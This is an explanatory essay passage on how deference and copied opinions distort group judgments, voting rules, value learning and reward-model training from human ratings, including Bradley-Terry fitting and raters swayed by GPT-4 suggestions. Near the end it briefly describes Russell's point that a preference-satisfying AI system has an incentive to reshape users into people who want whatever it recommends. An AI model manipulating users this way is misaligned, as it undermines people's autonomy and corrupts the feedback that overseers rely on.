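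With delegation, groups were less accurate than they would have been under universal voting in three of four comparisons, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers therefore used the participants' choices to simulate 100,000 repetitions of the experiment. In these simulations, universal voting was right more than two thirds of the time when it disagreed with delegation, but only slightly more than a third of the time when it disagreed with abstention.

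One explanation is that people compared their own accuracy with an expert's and forgot that others were delegating too. Someone whose hint is 55 per cent reliable should defer to an expert at 70 per cent if nobody else is voting. To see whether the exact percentages caused the problem, the researchers ran another experiment in which participants watched moving dots for one second and judged their direction. Nobody had precise figures for anyone's accuracy, and the experts were the top fifth of recent performers. People again delegated much more often than they abstained. In simulations, universal voting was the most accurate this time, voting with abstention was a close second, and delegation was the least accurate.

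In another experiment, Berinsky and colleagues had groups of people who knew each other answer general-knowledge questions. Mooers and colleagues report that the results were encouraging about whether people choose competent delegates and avoid giving anyone too many votes. But delegation did not lead to significantly more correct answers than majority voting.

These results apply to people who delegate because they trust someone's knowledge. They don't count against Ann's delegation if she simply wants Ben to have his way, because then her choice has no correct answer. But they still matter to a town that treats her vote as a judgment about which plan is better.

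### The effective number of opinions

People can influence one another without copying exactly. For numerical estimates, a simple formula measures how much this reduces the value of a large group. Suppose *n* planners estimate the cost of the library. None is biased, all have the same expected squared error *v*, and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The expected squared error of their average is

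*v* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*.

If *m* planners made independent estimates of the same quality, the figure would be *v*/*m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

This is the effective number of estimates, which equals *n* if the planners work independently (*r* = 0) and 1 if they all copy one colleague (*r* = 1). With a correlation of 0.5, ten planners count as about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred count as slightly less than two. With a correlation of 0.1, ten count as about 5.3 and a hundred as about 9.2. The formula also applies when people who rate an AI system's answers copy one another's ratings, if their errors meet the same conditions.

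Copying can even make an average less accurate. If Ben and Cara make independent estimates, the average of the two has an expected squared error of *v*/2. If Ann copies Ben and the town averages all three, Ben's estimate gets two thirds of the weight and the expected squared error rises to 5*v*/9. Double counting is an error here because it reduces accuracy, regardless of one's views about equality.

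The formula is only a rough guide for votes, and a single correlation doesn't show how the dependence arises. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of two doctors who both diagnose a disease. The doctors may have used the same test results, trained in similar ways or talked to each other. All three could produce the same correlation, but a new test would help most if the doctors had relied on the same faulty result. The paper cites experiments suggesting that people often fail to notice the redundancy when sources share evidence.

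### Gurus and critical followers

In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks how a novice should choose between experts who disagree. Counting the experts on each side can mislead. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own testimony. Similarly, a rumour does not become more credible when someone hears it from a fourth person who got it from the first.

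Goldman proves the point using likelihood ratios, which compare how probable some evidence is if a claim is true and if it is false. Suppose the claim is that the park is the better plan. The likelihood ratio for Ben and Ann both supporting it is the ratio for Ben's support alone, multiplied by

*P*(Ann agrees with Ben, if the park is better)/*P*(Ann agrees with Ben, if the park is worse).

Ann's support is evidence only if she is more likely to agree with Ben when he is right than when he is wrong. If she always agrees with him, both probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and her support changes nothing. The same holds if she agrees with him 80 per cent of the time whether he is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

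In the earlier case, Ben and Cara are each right 70 per cent of the time, and their opposing judgments cancel out, leaving a 50 per cent chance that the park is better. The table shows how much Ann's support for the park adds to that chance, assuming that when she checks Ben's reasons she sometimes corrects his mistakes but never introduces new ones.

| How Ann reaches her view | Her fraction | Chance that the park is better |
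|---|---|---|
| Always follows Ben | 1 | 50% |
| Follows Ben 80% of the time, right or wrong | 1 | 50% |
| Judges independently, with 60% accuracy | 1.5 | 60% |
| Judges independently, with 70% accuracy | 2.33 | 70% |
| Checks Ben's reasons and catches half his mistakes | 2 | 67% |
| Checks Ben's reasons and catches two thirds of his mistakes | 3 | 75% |

A critical follower can therefore be more useful than another independent judge. Pilditch and colleagues cite experiments in which people failed to see that dependent sources can be more informative than independent ones.

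Goldman accepts that agreement counts when people reach it partly independently, either by doing their own research or by critically examining someone else's reasons. But the novice needs some reason to think they did. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that we should presume that experts' opinions are independent unless we know otherwise. Goldman answered that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties. He concluded that a smaller group can deserve more trust than a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on one another.

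Jennifer Lackey challenged the wider principle that a wholly dependent opinion has no weight. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) sets out her argument and answers it. Lackey distinguishes two ways of relying on someone. If Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam without thinking, his answer adds nothing. But if he first checks her reasoning, or at least makes sure that she is good at logic, she argues that his agreement counts for something, even though he got his answer from Beth. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence.

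Lackey thinks the case of thoughtless copying does not support the principle either. She applies the principle to people who are equally well informed and equally rational, but a student who copies blindly is less rational than the one he copies. So we don't need dependence to explain why his answer is worthless.

Barnett replies with an example in which nobody is irrational. Dawn and millions of other people judge a chick's sex by looking at it. Dawn uses one method and everyone else uses another. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody misapplies either. If Dawn says a chick is female and the millions say it is male, the chance that it is male is only 50 per cent, since each side has used only one method. The millions' opinions are redundant, even if they learned their method separately and never met, because we could have predicted all of them from any one.

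On his account, a second opinion adds nothing if we could have predicted it with certainty from the first. This also explains Lackey's cases. Chad's decision to copy Beth is evidence about her reliability when we do not know whether he will find her trustworthy. If we already know that he trusts her, his copying adds no evidence, and we would have just as much reason to believe her if he fell ill and missed the exam.

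An opinion can be accurate without being useful. Barnett imagines that Dawn asks three friends who have worked independently and adopts the most popular answer. If each friend is right 60 per cent of the time, Dawn is right 64.8 per cent of the time, which makes her the most reliable of the four, but anyone who has already heard from her friends learns nothing from her.

Ann's motive for deferring therefore matters. If she has vetted Ben's judgment, her support may show that he is reliable. If she simply wants him to be happy, she would back the park however bad his judgment was, so her support is no evidence that the park is better. It can still be evidence of what Ben wants. If he is abroad and has told only Ann, her vote for the park is in effect a copy of his, and a town that wants to know his opinion should count it once.

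*When experts disagree* (2006) objects more generally that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not always true and that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra is sound, though. If we know that Ann is equally likely to agree with Ben whether he is right or wrong, her agreement cannot change the odds that he is right. But novices seldom know this, and a follower they are unsure about may deserve some weight.

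### Opinion leaders

A group may remain accurate even when many of its voters listen to the same person. Estlund (1994) argues in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that the presence of opinion leaders does not by itself determine whether votes are independent, and that deferring to them can make a majority more reliable under certain conditions.

In the simplest case, each follower chooses a different adviser. Suppose three people who would each be right 60 per cent of the time on their own follow separate advisers who are each right 80 per cent of the time. If the advisers judge independently, the three votes are also independent, and the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. The followers add nothing to what their advisers said, but their votes reflect the advisers' better judgment.

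A single leader is riskier, and the result depends on how often voters follow the leader. Suppose the leader is right 80 per cent of the time. Each voter separately has some chance of copying the leader and otherwise makes an independent judgment that is right 60 per cent of the time.

| Chance of copying the leader | A voter's accuracy when the leader is right | A voter's accuracy when the leader is wrong | Accuracy of a very large majority |
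|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 54% | Close to 100% |
| 20% | 68% | 48% | Close to 80% |

If voters copy the leader 10 per cent of the time, each voter is right 62 per cent of the time overall, and the majority of a large electorate will probably be right even when the leader is wrong. If they copy the leader 20 per cent of the time, each voter's overall accuracy rises to 64 per cent, but the majority will probably be wrong whenever the leader is. The majority starts to follow the leader's mistakes when the copying rate passes one in six.

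A good leader may do harm because people have more reason to copy someone who is usually right. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) argues that Condorcet's theorem can fail if the leader's opinions are reliable, and that bad leaders may be better than good ones in this respect. Very large groups can lose the most accuracy, since they would have been accurate without the leader. If three committee members are each right 60 per cent of the time and vote independently, their majority is right only 64.8 per cent of the time, so they would do better to always follow a leader who is right more often than that.

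### Voting for everyone's sake

Voters can also consider other people's interests directly, without following anyone. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) studies whether this improves election results. It measures a voting rule by its distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best option's total utility to the winner's.

The first example has 100 voters. Fifty would gain 1 each from option *a* and nothing from *b*, and the other fifty would gain 100 each from *b* and nothing from *a*. The vote is tied, and if the tie-break favours *a*, society gets a total of 50 instead of 5,000. No rule that simply picks a winner from people's rankings can avoid this kind of mistake, because rankings do not show how much each person has at stake.

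Flanigan and colleagues then suppose that voters rank options by a mixture of their own utility and the average utility of everyone. A voter with public spirit *γ* values an option at

(1 − *γ*) × own utility + *γ* × average utility.

In the example, the average utility is 0.5 for *a* and 50 for *b*. Supporters of *a* switch to *b* once *γ* is above about 0.02, so even slight public spirit is enough to elect the better option unanimously.

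The model avoids double counting. If everyone has the same *γ*, everyone's effective weight is 1, so public spirit does not change the sum of utilities. But public spirit can greatly improve a vote, because ballots then include information about other people's stakes that they would otherwise omit.

With more options, the benefit depends on the voting rule. If every voter has at least some fixed amount of public spirit, distortion grows at most in proportion to the number of options under plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins. Under Copeland's rule, which picks the option that wins the most head-to-head contests, distortion stays below a limit that does not depend on the number of options. Similar guarantees hold for Copeland's rule even if up to half the voters are entirely selfish, and they weaken only gradually if voters misjudge how much others would gain.

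These guarantees concern the worst case, so more public spirit can still worsen the result of a particular election. Suppose *a* is slightly better for society than *b*, and *c* is far worse than either. Under plurality voting, *b* wins with 45 votes against 40 for *c* and 15 for *a*. If ten of *b*'s supporters become more public-spirited and switch to *a*, *c* wins with 40 votes to 35 for *b* and 25 for *a*. Flanigan and colleagues prove that more public spirit can worsen the result under every reasonable voting rule except dictatorship.

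To reach their findings, the researchers also assume that people's utilities are comparable and that voters care about society as a whole. They distinguish this concern for society from altruism towards particular people or groups. Ann's concern for Ben is altruism towards a particular person. It gives the park a majority of two to one, although the library would benefit the three townspeople more in total. If she weighed everyone's gains equally, she would vote for the library.

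The researchers suggest that public discussion could encourage the broader kind of concern, and cite evidence that deliberation can increase public spirit and empathy for members of other social groups. They also argue that officials should not simply work out which option has the highest total utility and choose it themselves, because voters in a democracy are entitled to decide how much weight to give to the good of society.

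## Learning values from people who defer

Value learning is the attempt to work out from human behaviour, statements or ratings what an AI system should aim at. Voters know whose interests they had in mind when they marked their ballots, but a system that learns by observing people has to infer this from what they do. When people defer to others, the system may misread a person's motives, and it may then count some wishes or opinions more than once when it combines what it has learned about many people.

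### Inferring motives from choices

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. He argues that this uncertainty would give the machine a reason to let people switch it off.

Suppose a machine of this kind has data showing that Ann chose the park and that Ben wants it. Her choice looks the same whether she cares about Ben, trusts his judgment about what the town needs, fears him or just likes parks, so the machine needs data on what she does when circumstances change. The table shows three changes, each on its own. In every case except the one where she just likes parks, Ann herself would gain a little from the library.

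| Change | Ann cares about Ben | Ann trusts his judgment | Ann fears him | Ann likes parks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben loses interest in parks and wants the library for himself, but still thinks the park is better for the town | Switches | Stays | Switches | Stays |
| Ann can choose in secret | Stays | Stays | Switches | Stays |
| Ann studies both plans and finds that the library is better for the town | Stays | Switches | Stays | Stays |

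Each motive produces a different pattern, so the machine can identify her motive from the three results. It needs all three because any two would leave a pair of motives it could not tell apart.

If Ann has several motives for backing the park, the machine can estimate their strengths by varying how much the library is worth to her. Suppose she backs the park until the library is worth 10 to her when others can see her choice, but only until it is worth 6 when she chooses in secret. If the strengths of her motives add up, fear accounts for 4 of the 10.

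Asking Ann to imagine these changes would be easier than making them. But if she fears Ben, she may not answer honestly unless she is sure he will never see her answers. People also misjudge how they would act, and they may not know why they follow someone.

The machine must allow for mistakes too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common way to do this, called Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(*βU*), where *U* is the expected utility of the choice and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If *β* is zero, people choose at random, and as *β* grows, they get closer to always choosing the best option.

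Allowing for human mistakes can make things worse if the machine has left out the true explanation. In Russell's example, a robot named Robbie believes that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to his owner, Harriet, and that a paperclip and a staple together are worth a dollar. Harriet refuses to swap one staple for four paperclips. Robbie treats her refusal as a mistake, because he believes four paperclips are worth at least a dollar and a staple at most 75 cents. The mistake would be smallest if a paperclip were worth 25 cents, so each further refusal makes him surer of that figure, although the true value to her is lower.

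A machine that assumed everyone was self-regarding would make the same mistake about Ann. It would infer from her choices that she likes parks, and grow more confident with every observation. If Ben then moved away, it would keep offering her parks.

Observing behaviour cannot by itself rule out even very strange explanations for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that favouring simple models of human decision-making cannot exclude the possibility that people consistently do the opposite of what they want. A machine that learns values therefore needs some assumptions about people that it did not get from watching them.

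### Russell's model of caring

Russell models concern for others much as Mori does, with intrinsic well-being, *w*, in place of self-regarding utility. He calls the coefficients caring factors. For two people, Alice and Bob, the utilities are

*U*(Alice) = *w*(Alice) + *a* × *w*(Bob),

*U*(Bob) = *w*(Bob) + *b* × *w*(Alice).

Because each of them cares only about the other's intrinsic well-being, the equations have no echoes. Russell supposes that Robbie maximizes the sum of the two utilities, which is

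(1 + *b*) × *w*(Alice) + (1 + *a*) × *w*(Bob).

Each person's concern for the other therefore increases the other's effective weight. If Alice is selfish and Bob is kind, Robbie will usually leave Bob with less well-being than Alice, just as the most generous of the five siblings had the least weight in the family's decisions. Russell thinks Bob would not resent this and would even resist a transfer from Alice to himself, because the transfer would make him less happy overall.

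That does not generally follow from the model. Suppose a person's well-being is the square root of the money they have, Alice is selfish (*a* = 0), and Bob cares about her as much as about himself (*b* = 1). Robbie has £500 to divide.

| Division | Alice's well-being | Bob's well-being | Bob's utility | Sum of both utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £400 to Alice, £100 to Bob | 20 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
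| £250 each | 15.8 | 15.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |

Robbie chooses the unequal division because it has the highest sum. Bob would be happier with equal shares, so he would welcome a transfer of £150 from Alice. Bob counts Alice's well-being once, whereas Robbie counts it once for her sake and again for Bob's.

Russell's description fits some cases. If each pound adds the same amount to anyone's well-being and Bob cares more about Alice than about himself, he will want her to have everything, which is what Robbie will give her. Russell suggests thinking of Alice as Bob's newborn daughter. Even where Bob disagrees with the division, it may produce the most happiness, provided his pleasure in Alice's well-being is real. In that case the sum measures welfare correctly, although Bob doesn't get the division he asked for.

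Beliefs can also change the weights. Russell's slides *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019) summarize a result he obtained with Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai. When people disagree about the future, an efficient policy gives more weight to those whose predictions come true. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara start with equal weights. Ben thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a flood, Ann copies his forecast, and Cara puts the chance at 40 per cent. If the flood comes, multiplying each person's weight by their forecast gives Ann and Ben 40 per cent of the total each and Cara 20 per cent. Ann's interests now count for more because she copied Ben's forecast, though both would have lost weight if the flood had not come.

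### Negative caring factors

If Alice's caring factor is negative, she gains from Bob's losses. Russell calls this negative altruism and agrees with Harsanyi that it should not count. He thinks designers may cautiously bias a system against such preferences, and the slides contain a blunter instruction to "zero out" these preferences.

To do this, a machine has to know which preferences are negative. Ann may choose the park over the library out of affection for Ben or resentment of Cara. The machine could find out which by offering her a choice between the library and an empty site. If she only cares about Ben, she will take the library, which is worth 3 to her. If she resents Cara and would lose 10 from seeing her get the library, she will leave the site empty. If her motive is affection, it counts, and the park wins by 20 to 15. If it is resentment, the machine removes it, and the library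 wins by 15 to 10.

Russell thinks that envy and pride are much more common than sadism, and that they work in roughly the same way. Suppose Alice cares about Bob with a factor of 0.5 but also envies him, losing 0.25 for every unit by which his well-being exceeds hers. Her utility is

*w*(Alice) + 0.5 × *w*(Bob) − 0.25 × [*w*(Bob) − *w*(Alice)] = 1.25 × *w*(Alice) + 0.25 × *w*(Bob).

Dividing by 1.25 shows that she ranks all outcomes exactly as she would with a caring factor of 0.2 and no envy. A machine that ignores envy should use 0.5 for an envious Alice and 0.2 for an Alice who simply cares less, but both would make the same choices between these outcomes. Russell acknowledges this difficulty and also warns that pride and envy may be essential to self-esteem, so designers should think carefully before ignoring them.

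Setting negative factors to zero answers only part of Dworkin's complaint. It protects Cara from people who dislike her, but she can still lose because people like Ben more. A machine that followed Mori's theorem on individual sovereignty would not need to sort kind wishes from unkind ones, since neither would affect choices where only one person's outcome is at stake.

### What people would want on reflection

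Some deference would disappear if people knew more. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He gave the example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. If you choose box A because you wrongly guess that the diamond is there, in a sense you still want box B.

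If Ann chose box A because she trusted Ben's guess, she would change her mind once she knew where the diamond was. If she backs the park because she trusts his judgment, she would no longer need to defer once she knew as much as he does. She might still agree with him, but for her own reasons. If she defers out of fear and Ben really does have a temper, she might still defer when better informed, though she may wish she were braver. If she defers out of love, she could still defer even if she were better informed and braver, because she need not be wrong about anything to want Ben to be happy.

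Extrapolation therefore doesn't remove double counting that comes from love. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes largely agree, rather than just add them up, and to let objections block an action more easily than support could justify one. Cara's objection might then stop the AI from choosing the park. But in a town where 99 people out of 100 adore Ben, nearly everyone might agree on the park because Ben likes parks.

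It is also unclear whether the extrapolated Ann would want Ben to have what he asks for now or what he would ask for if he were better informed. If her extrapolated wishes depend on his and his depend on hers, the AI must again solve equations for mutual concern. Better information would not help Avery and Briar, who each want only what the other wants, because neither is missing any facts.

Armstrong starts closer to what people want now. His method collects a person's existing preferences, which often conflict, and weights each by how strongly the person holds it. It then uses the person's meta-preferences (preferences about their own preferences) to adjust the weights and even how it combines the preferences. Ann's deference to Ben will count for less if she wishes she stood up to him more often, but will keep its weight if she is proud of putting him first. Armstrong would disregard preferences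 that people form only in extreme conditions, such as under the influence of drugs, and he is wary of relying on hypothetical people as remote from us as Yudkowsky's.

This has the advantage of asking what Ann thinks of her own deference. But a woman who grew up believing that her interests matter less than her husband's may also think that a good wife ought to believe it. She would then endorse her own deference, so consulting her meta-preference would not correct it.

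Russell also relies on meta-preferences, but he would ask people which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable. Someone might approve of changes that come from travel, introspection or debate without knowing what they will want afterwards. Ann could likewise reject a preference because it came from pressure, even if she doesn't yet know what she would want without that pressure. Russell suggests that children may learn what their parents and friends want and then adopt those preferences as their own. Such a preference began as deference but would no longer change if the parents changed their minds.

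Armstrong's method produces one person's overall preferences, so someone still has to combine them with other people's. Ann could also have a view about how to combine them. She might not want the town to count her concern for Ben on top of his own gain, and under Sobel's autonomy principle, she could decide whether it does.

Philosophers face a similar problem when they explain morality by what idealised advisers would prefer. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, asks what happens to such theories if the advisers disagree. He distinguishes this problem from adding up people's interests and from designing voting rules, and Ann's concern for Ben is treated differently in each.

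| Purpose of combining preferences | Preferences that count | Ann's concern for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| To compare how well off people are | Self-interested ones that are rational and informed | Excluded |
| To find out what is morally better | Impartial ones held by idealised advisers | Excluded |
| To decide by voting | Whatever voters prefer, for any reason | Included |

Ann's concern is neither self-interested nor impartial, so it counts only in a vote. If a developer says only that an AI system should follow human preferences, it is still unclear whether Ann's concern will count.

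Adler then looks for a rule to combine the advisers' moral preferences. His conditions include the Pareto principle, anonymity, and a requirement that the ranking of two options depend only on how the advisers rank those two. If advisers can disagree in any way and there are more than two options, the only rule that meets his conditions is the Unanimity Rule, which ranks one option above another only when the advisers agree. Majority voting becomes possible if advisers can disagree only in certain ways, but a further consistency condition and a mild axiom together rule it out.

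Copied opinions do no harm under the Unanimity Rule. If nine advisers copy a tenth, the ten together have the same effect as one. But a single dissenter is enough to prevent a ranking, so an AI system that relied on this rule might be unable to rank many of its options morally.

### How a reward model adds up ratings

Chatbot developers generally need a score for every answer, so they cannot wait for everyone to agree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose the better of two answers. Developers use these comparisons to build a reward model, a program that scores each answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) treat this as a problem in social choice theory, with raters as the voters and answers as the candidates.

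Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns scores into probabilities. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

*e*^*r*(A) / [*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B)].

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap of 1 in favour of A gives 73 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the actual ratings most probable. For just two answers, this happens when the predicted share of ratings for A equals the actual share. If *n*(A) raters prefer A and *n*(B) prefer B, the fitted gap is therefore

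*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln[*n*(A)/*n*(B)].

Suppose four people independently judge that A is better and one judges that B is better. Five more people then copy the one who chose B.

| Ratings used | For A | For B | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 4 | 6 | ln(6/4) = 0.41 in favour of B |
| Without the five copies | 4 | 1 | ln 4 = 1.39 in favour of A |

The copies have reversed the result, so training on all ten ratings will teach the chatbot to prefer B. Collecting more ratings from the same population will not correct this. If six people in every ten share that one opinion, a larger sample will only make the estimate of 60 per cent more precise.

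Whether this is an error depends on what the ratings are for. If they are evidence about which answer is better, and the five raters who judged independently are equally reliable, the developers should use the 4 to 1 ratio among those five. If the ratings give each rater a say in how the chatbot behaves, all six choices of B count, because the five followers were entitled to take someone else's advice. If the ratings are meant to predict how satisfied people will be, the developers need to know how much the followers would have liked each answer after reading both themselves.

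If the developers want independent evidence and know who copied whom, they can give each of the six people who chose B a weight of one sixth, which restores the gap of ln 4 in favour of A. When people influence one another without copying exactly, the effective number of estimates is a rough guide to how much to reduce their weights.

Finding the copies is harder. Two independent raters who are each right 80 per cent of the time will agree on 68 per cent of comparisons, so a pair who always agree may be copying, or may simply have the same taste. Shared mistakes would be better evidence of copying, because the two independent raters would both be wrong only 4 per cent of the time. But preference ratings may not contain mistakes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that this kind of rating typically has no "true label", because raters may legitimately want different things.

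### Copied raters and near-identical answers

Procaccia and colleagues study a different kind of duplication: nearly identical answers. Such answers are common when a language model writes them, and they can change the scores even if every rater judges independently.

The usual way to fit a reward model adds a penalty for extreme scores. Without it, an answer that won every comparison would get an infinite score. If raters compare every pair equally often, this method ranks answers by their average win rate, the average share of raters who prefer the answer to each of the others. The ranking resembles the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others each voter ranks below it, added up across voters.

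Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and 75 per cent prefer B to C. Someone then adds a copy of C with one adjective changed.

| | Average win rate before | Average win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| A | (60 + 60)/2 = 60% | (60 + 60 + 60)/3 = 60% |
| B | (40 + 75)/2 = 57.5% | (40 + 75 + 75)/3 = 63.3% |

B overtakes A, even though nobody has changed their mind, because B does especially well against C, and C now counts twice. Procaccia and colleagues solve this by giving less weight to answers that resemble others. In the example, C and its copy would share a single weight, so A would stay ahead. They prove that adding near-copies cannot change their method's scores by much. In their test on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the raters, near-copies affected the standard method significantly more than theirs.

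This method does not correct for raters who copy another rater's opinion. If A and B are quite different answers, the five followers will still put B ahead. Procaccia and colleagues assume that a randomly chosen rater judges each pair, and their algorithm receives no information about who the raters are, so it cannot distinguish six independent opinions from one opinion copied by five followers.

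Their paper also proves that missing information about raters causes problems even when raters don't copy each other. Two raters who each choose A 60 per cent of the time produce the same overall data as one who chooses it 99 per cent of the time and one who chooses it 21 per cent. The average gap between their scores for A and the alternative is 0.41 in the first case and 1.64 in the second. Comparisons, like ballots, hide how strongly people feel, so no algorithm can recover the average gap for every possible population, even with unlimited data.

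Other proposals to bring social choice theory into AI training have focused on disagreement. Procaccia and colleagues' survey of related work covers voting axioms for reward models, ways to combine diverse preferences, models tailored to individual users, and methods that tolerate corrupted ratings. It includes no method for raters who defer to one another.

One reason may be that voting theory usually starts from each person's equal right to a say, and anonymity forbids singling out followers for a lower weight. A rule could instead count each distinct pattern of ratings once, however many people gave it. With only two answers, that would also reduce the four people who independently chose A to one, and every contested question would end in a tie. Over many questions, the rule would penalize people with common tastes. Discounting copies fairly requires information about how people reached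 their opinions, which the ratings do not contain.

### Raters who ask a language model

Raters who don't know one another can still rely on the same source. Many can now ask a language model, and some projects build this into their procedures. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes how a team collected comparisons for training reward models. The guideline for human raters mentioned the use of language models. The team also had several language models judge pairs of answers under the same guideline, without the sentences about using language models. Each model first saw up to eight labelled comparisons as examples, so one questionable judgment among them could influence many of the models' ratings.

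In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how strongly a model's suggestions affect people. They recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about community resources and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people independently labeled each excerpt from a list of themes, such as mistrust of vaccines. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels that GPT-4 had chosen, shown as text, as text that disclosed the AI source, or already highlighted on the screen.

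| Number of people who had to agree | Share of GPT-4's labels they chose without suggestions | Share they chose with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Suggestions made people more confident but not faster. They also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. Without suggestions, a majority of workers found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, compared with 19 when workers were shown GPT-4's suggestions as text.

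Researchers often take agreement between raters as a sign of reliability. Here agreement rose because people had seen the same suggestion, as it would among followers of one opinion leader. Some of the change may have been an improvement, since the suggestions could have helped people notice themes they had missed. Nobody had an independent list of correct labels, so the experiment can't be used to check whether the labels improved. Schroeder and colleagues found no significant change in how often people failed simple checks of understanding.

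The suggestions also inflated GPT-4's own test results. Schroeder and colleagues scored the model's labels with a common measure that runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding the right labels and avoiding wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unassisted people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The second comparison counted GPT-4's labels twice, as the answers being tested and as part of the standard used to test them.

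Using several models may not provide independent opinions either. Llama 3.1, another language model, scored 0.44 against the unassisted workers but 0.62 against GPT-4, and the two models resembled each other more than either resembled those workers.

These workers were labelling themes rather than choosing between chatbot answers, and both models are now old. Experts might also resist suggestions better than online workers. But the experiment shows that labels can still depend on the model even when a person approves each one.

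If developers use such ratings for training, a model can influence its successor. Suppose 60 per cent of people who judge for themselves prefer A, but the current model favours B. If one rater in five asks the model and adopts its view, only 48 per cent of the ratings will favour A. The next model will then learn to favour B and give the next raters the same advice. The error will persist as long as more than one rater in six follows the model. If the first model had favoured A, the same raters would have kept A ahead. Schroeder and colleagues did not train a new model on their labels, so their results support only the first step of this process.

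Russell describes a related danger that can arise even if nobody asks for advice. An algorithm that selects content to maximize clicks can succeed either by showing users what they like or by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. A system rewarded for satisfying preferences has a similar incentive to make people easier to satisfy, and the easiest person to satisfy is one who wants whatever the system recommends. If everyone deferred to the system and the system deferred to everyone, they would be in the same position as Avery and Briar, and nothing would determine what the system should do.

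### Ratings as judgments about norms

A person who marks one answer as better may be judging it by a particular norm rather than expressing a wish. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that current training methods confuse such judgments with people's preferences all things considered. For example, a rater asked to choose the less harmful of two answers might mark that one even though she finds the other more entertaining and would prefer to receive it. Reward modeling treats her mark as a preference like any other.

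Suppose Ben wrote answer B, and Ann marks it as less harmful because she wants him to do well. Her preference is sincere, but she has not answered the question, so the developers have good reason to discard her rating. If she instead marks B as less harmful because she trusts his judgment about harm, her rating repeats his and should add little unless she has checked his reasons. On this view, developers should treat ratings as evidence and try to count independent judgments. If they want to know what users like, they could separately ask Ann which answer she would rather receive and count her reply.

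People still need a say in which norms the system should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many AI systems, each following standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and they reject aligning one powerful system with humanity's combined preferences. They want the people affected to negotiate the standards. If everyone had to agree, Ann's support would give Ben no advantage, because Cara could still refuse. If people voted instead, Ben's popularity would count again, and the arguments about whether it should count would return.

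It can be hard to tell whether raters are offering evidence or having their say, especially when they share a history. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) cites a study in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI. Their rules differed from the ones developers had written, partly because of the groups' experience of oppression. Suppose ten people from such a group all rate an answer as demeaning. A statistical check for dependence would find that their ratings are strongly correlated and might count them as only two ratings.

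The discount is reasonable if the ratings concern a fact that all ten people learned from the same source. But if each of them is reporting that the answer demeans people like them, then ten people have made the same complaint, and counting them as two would remove most of their influence.
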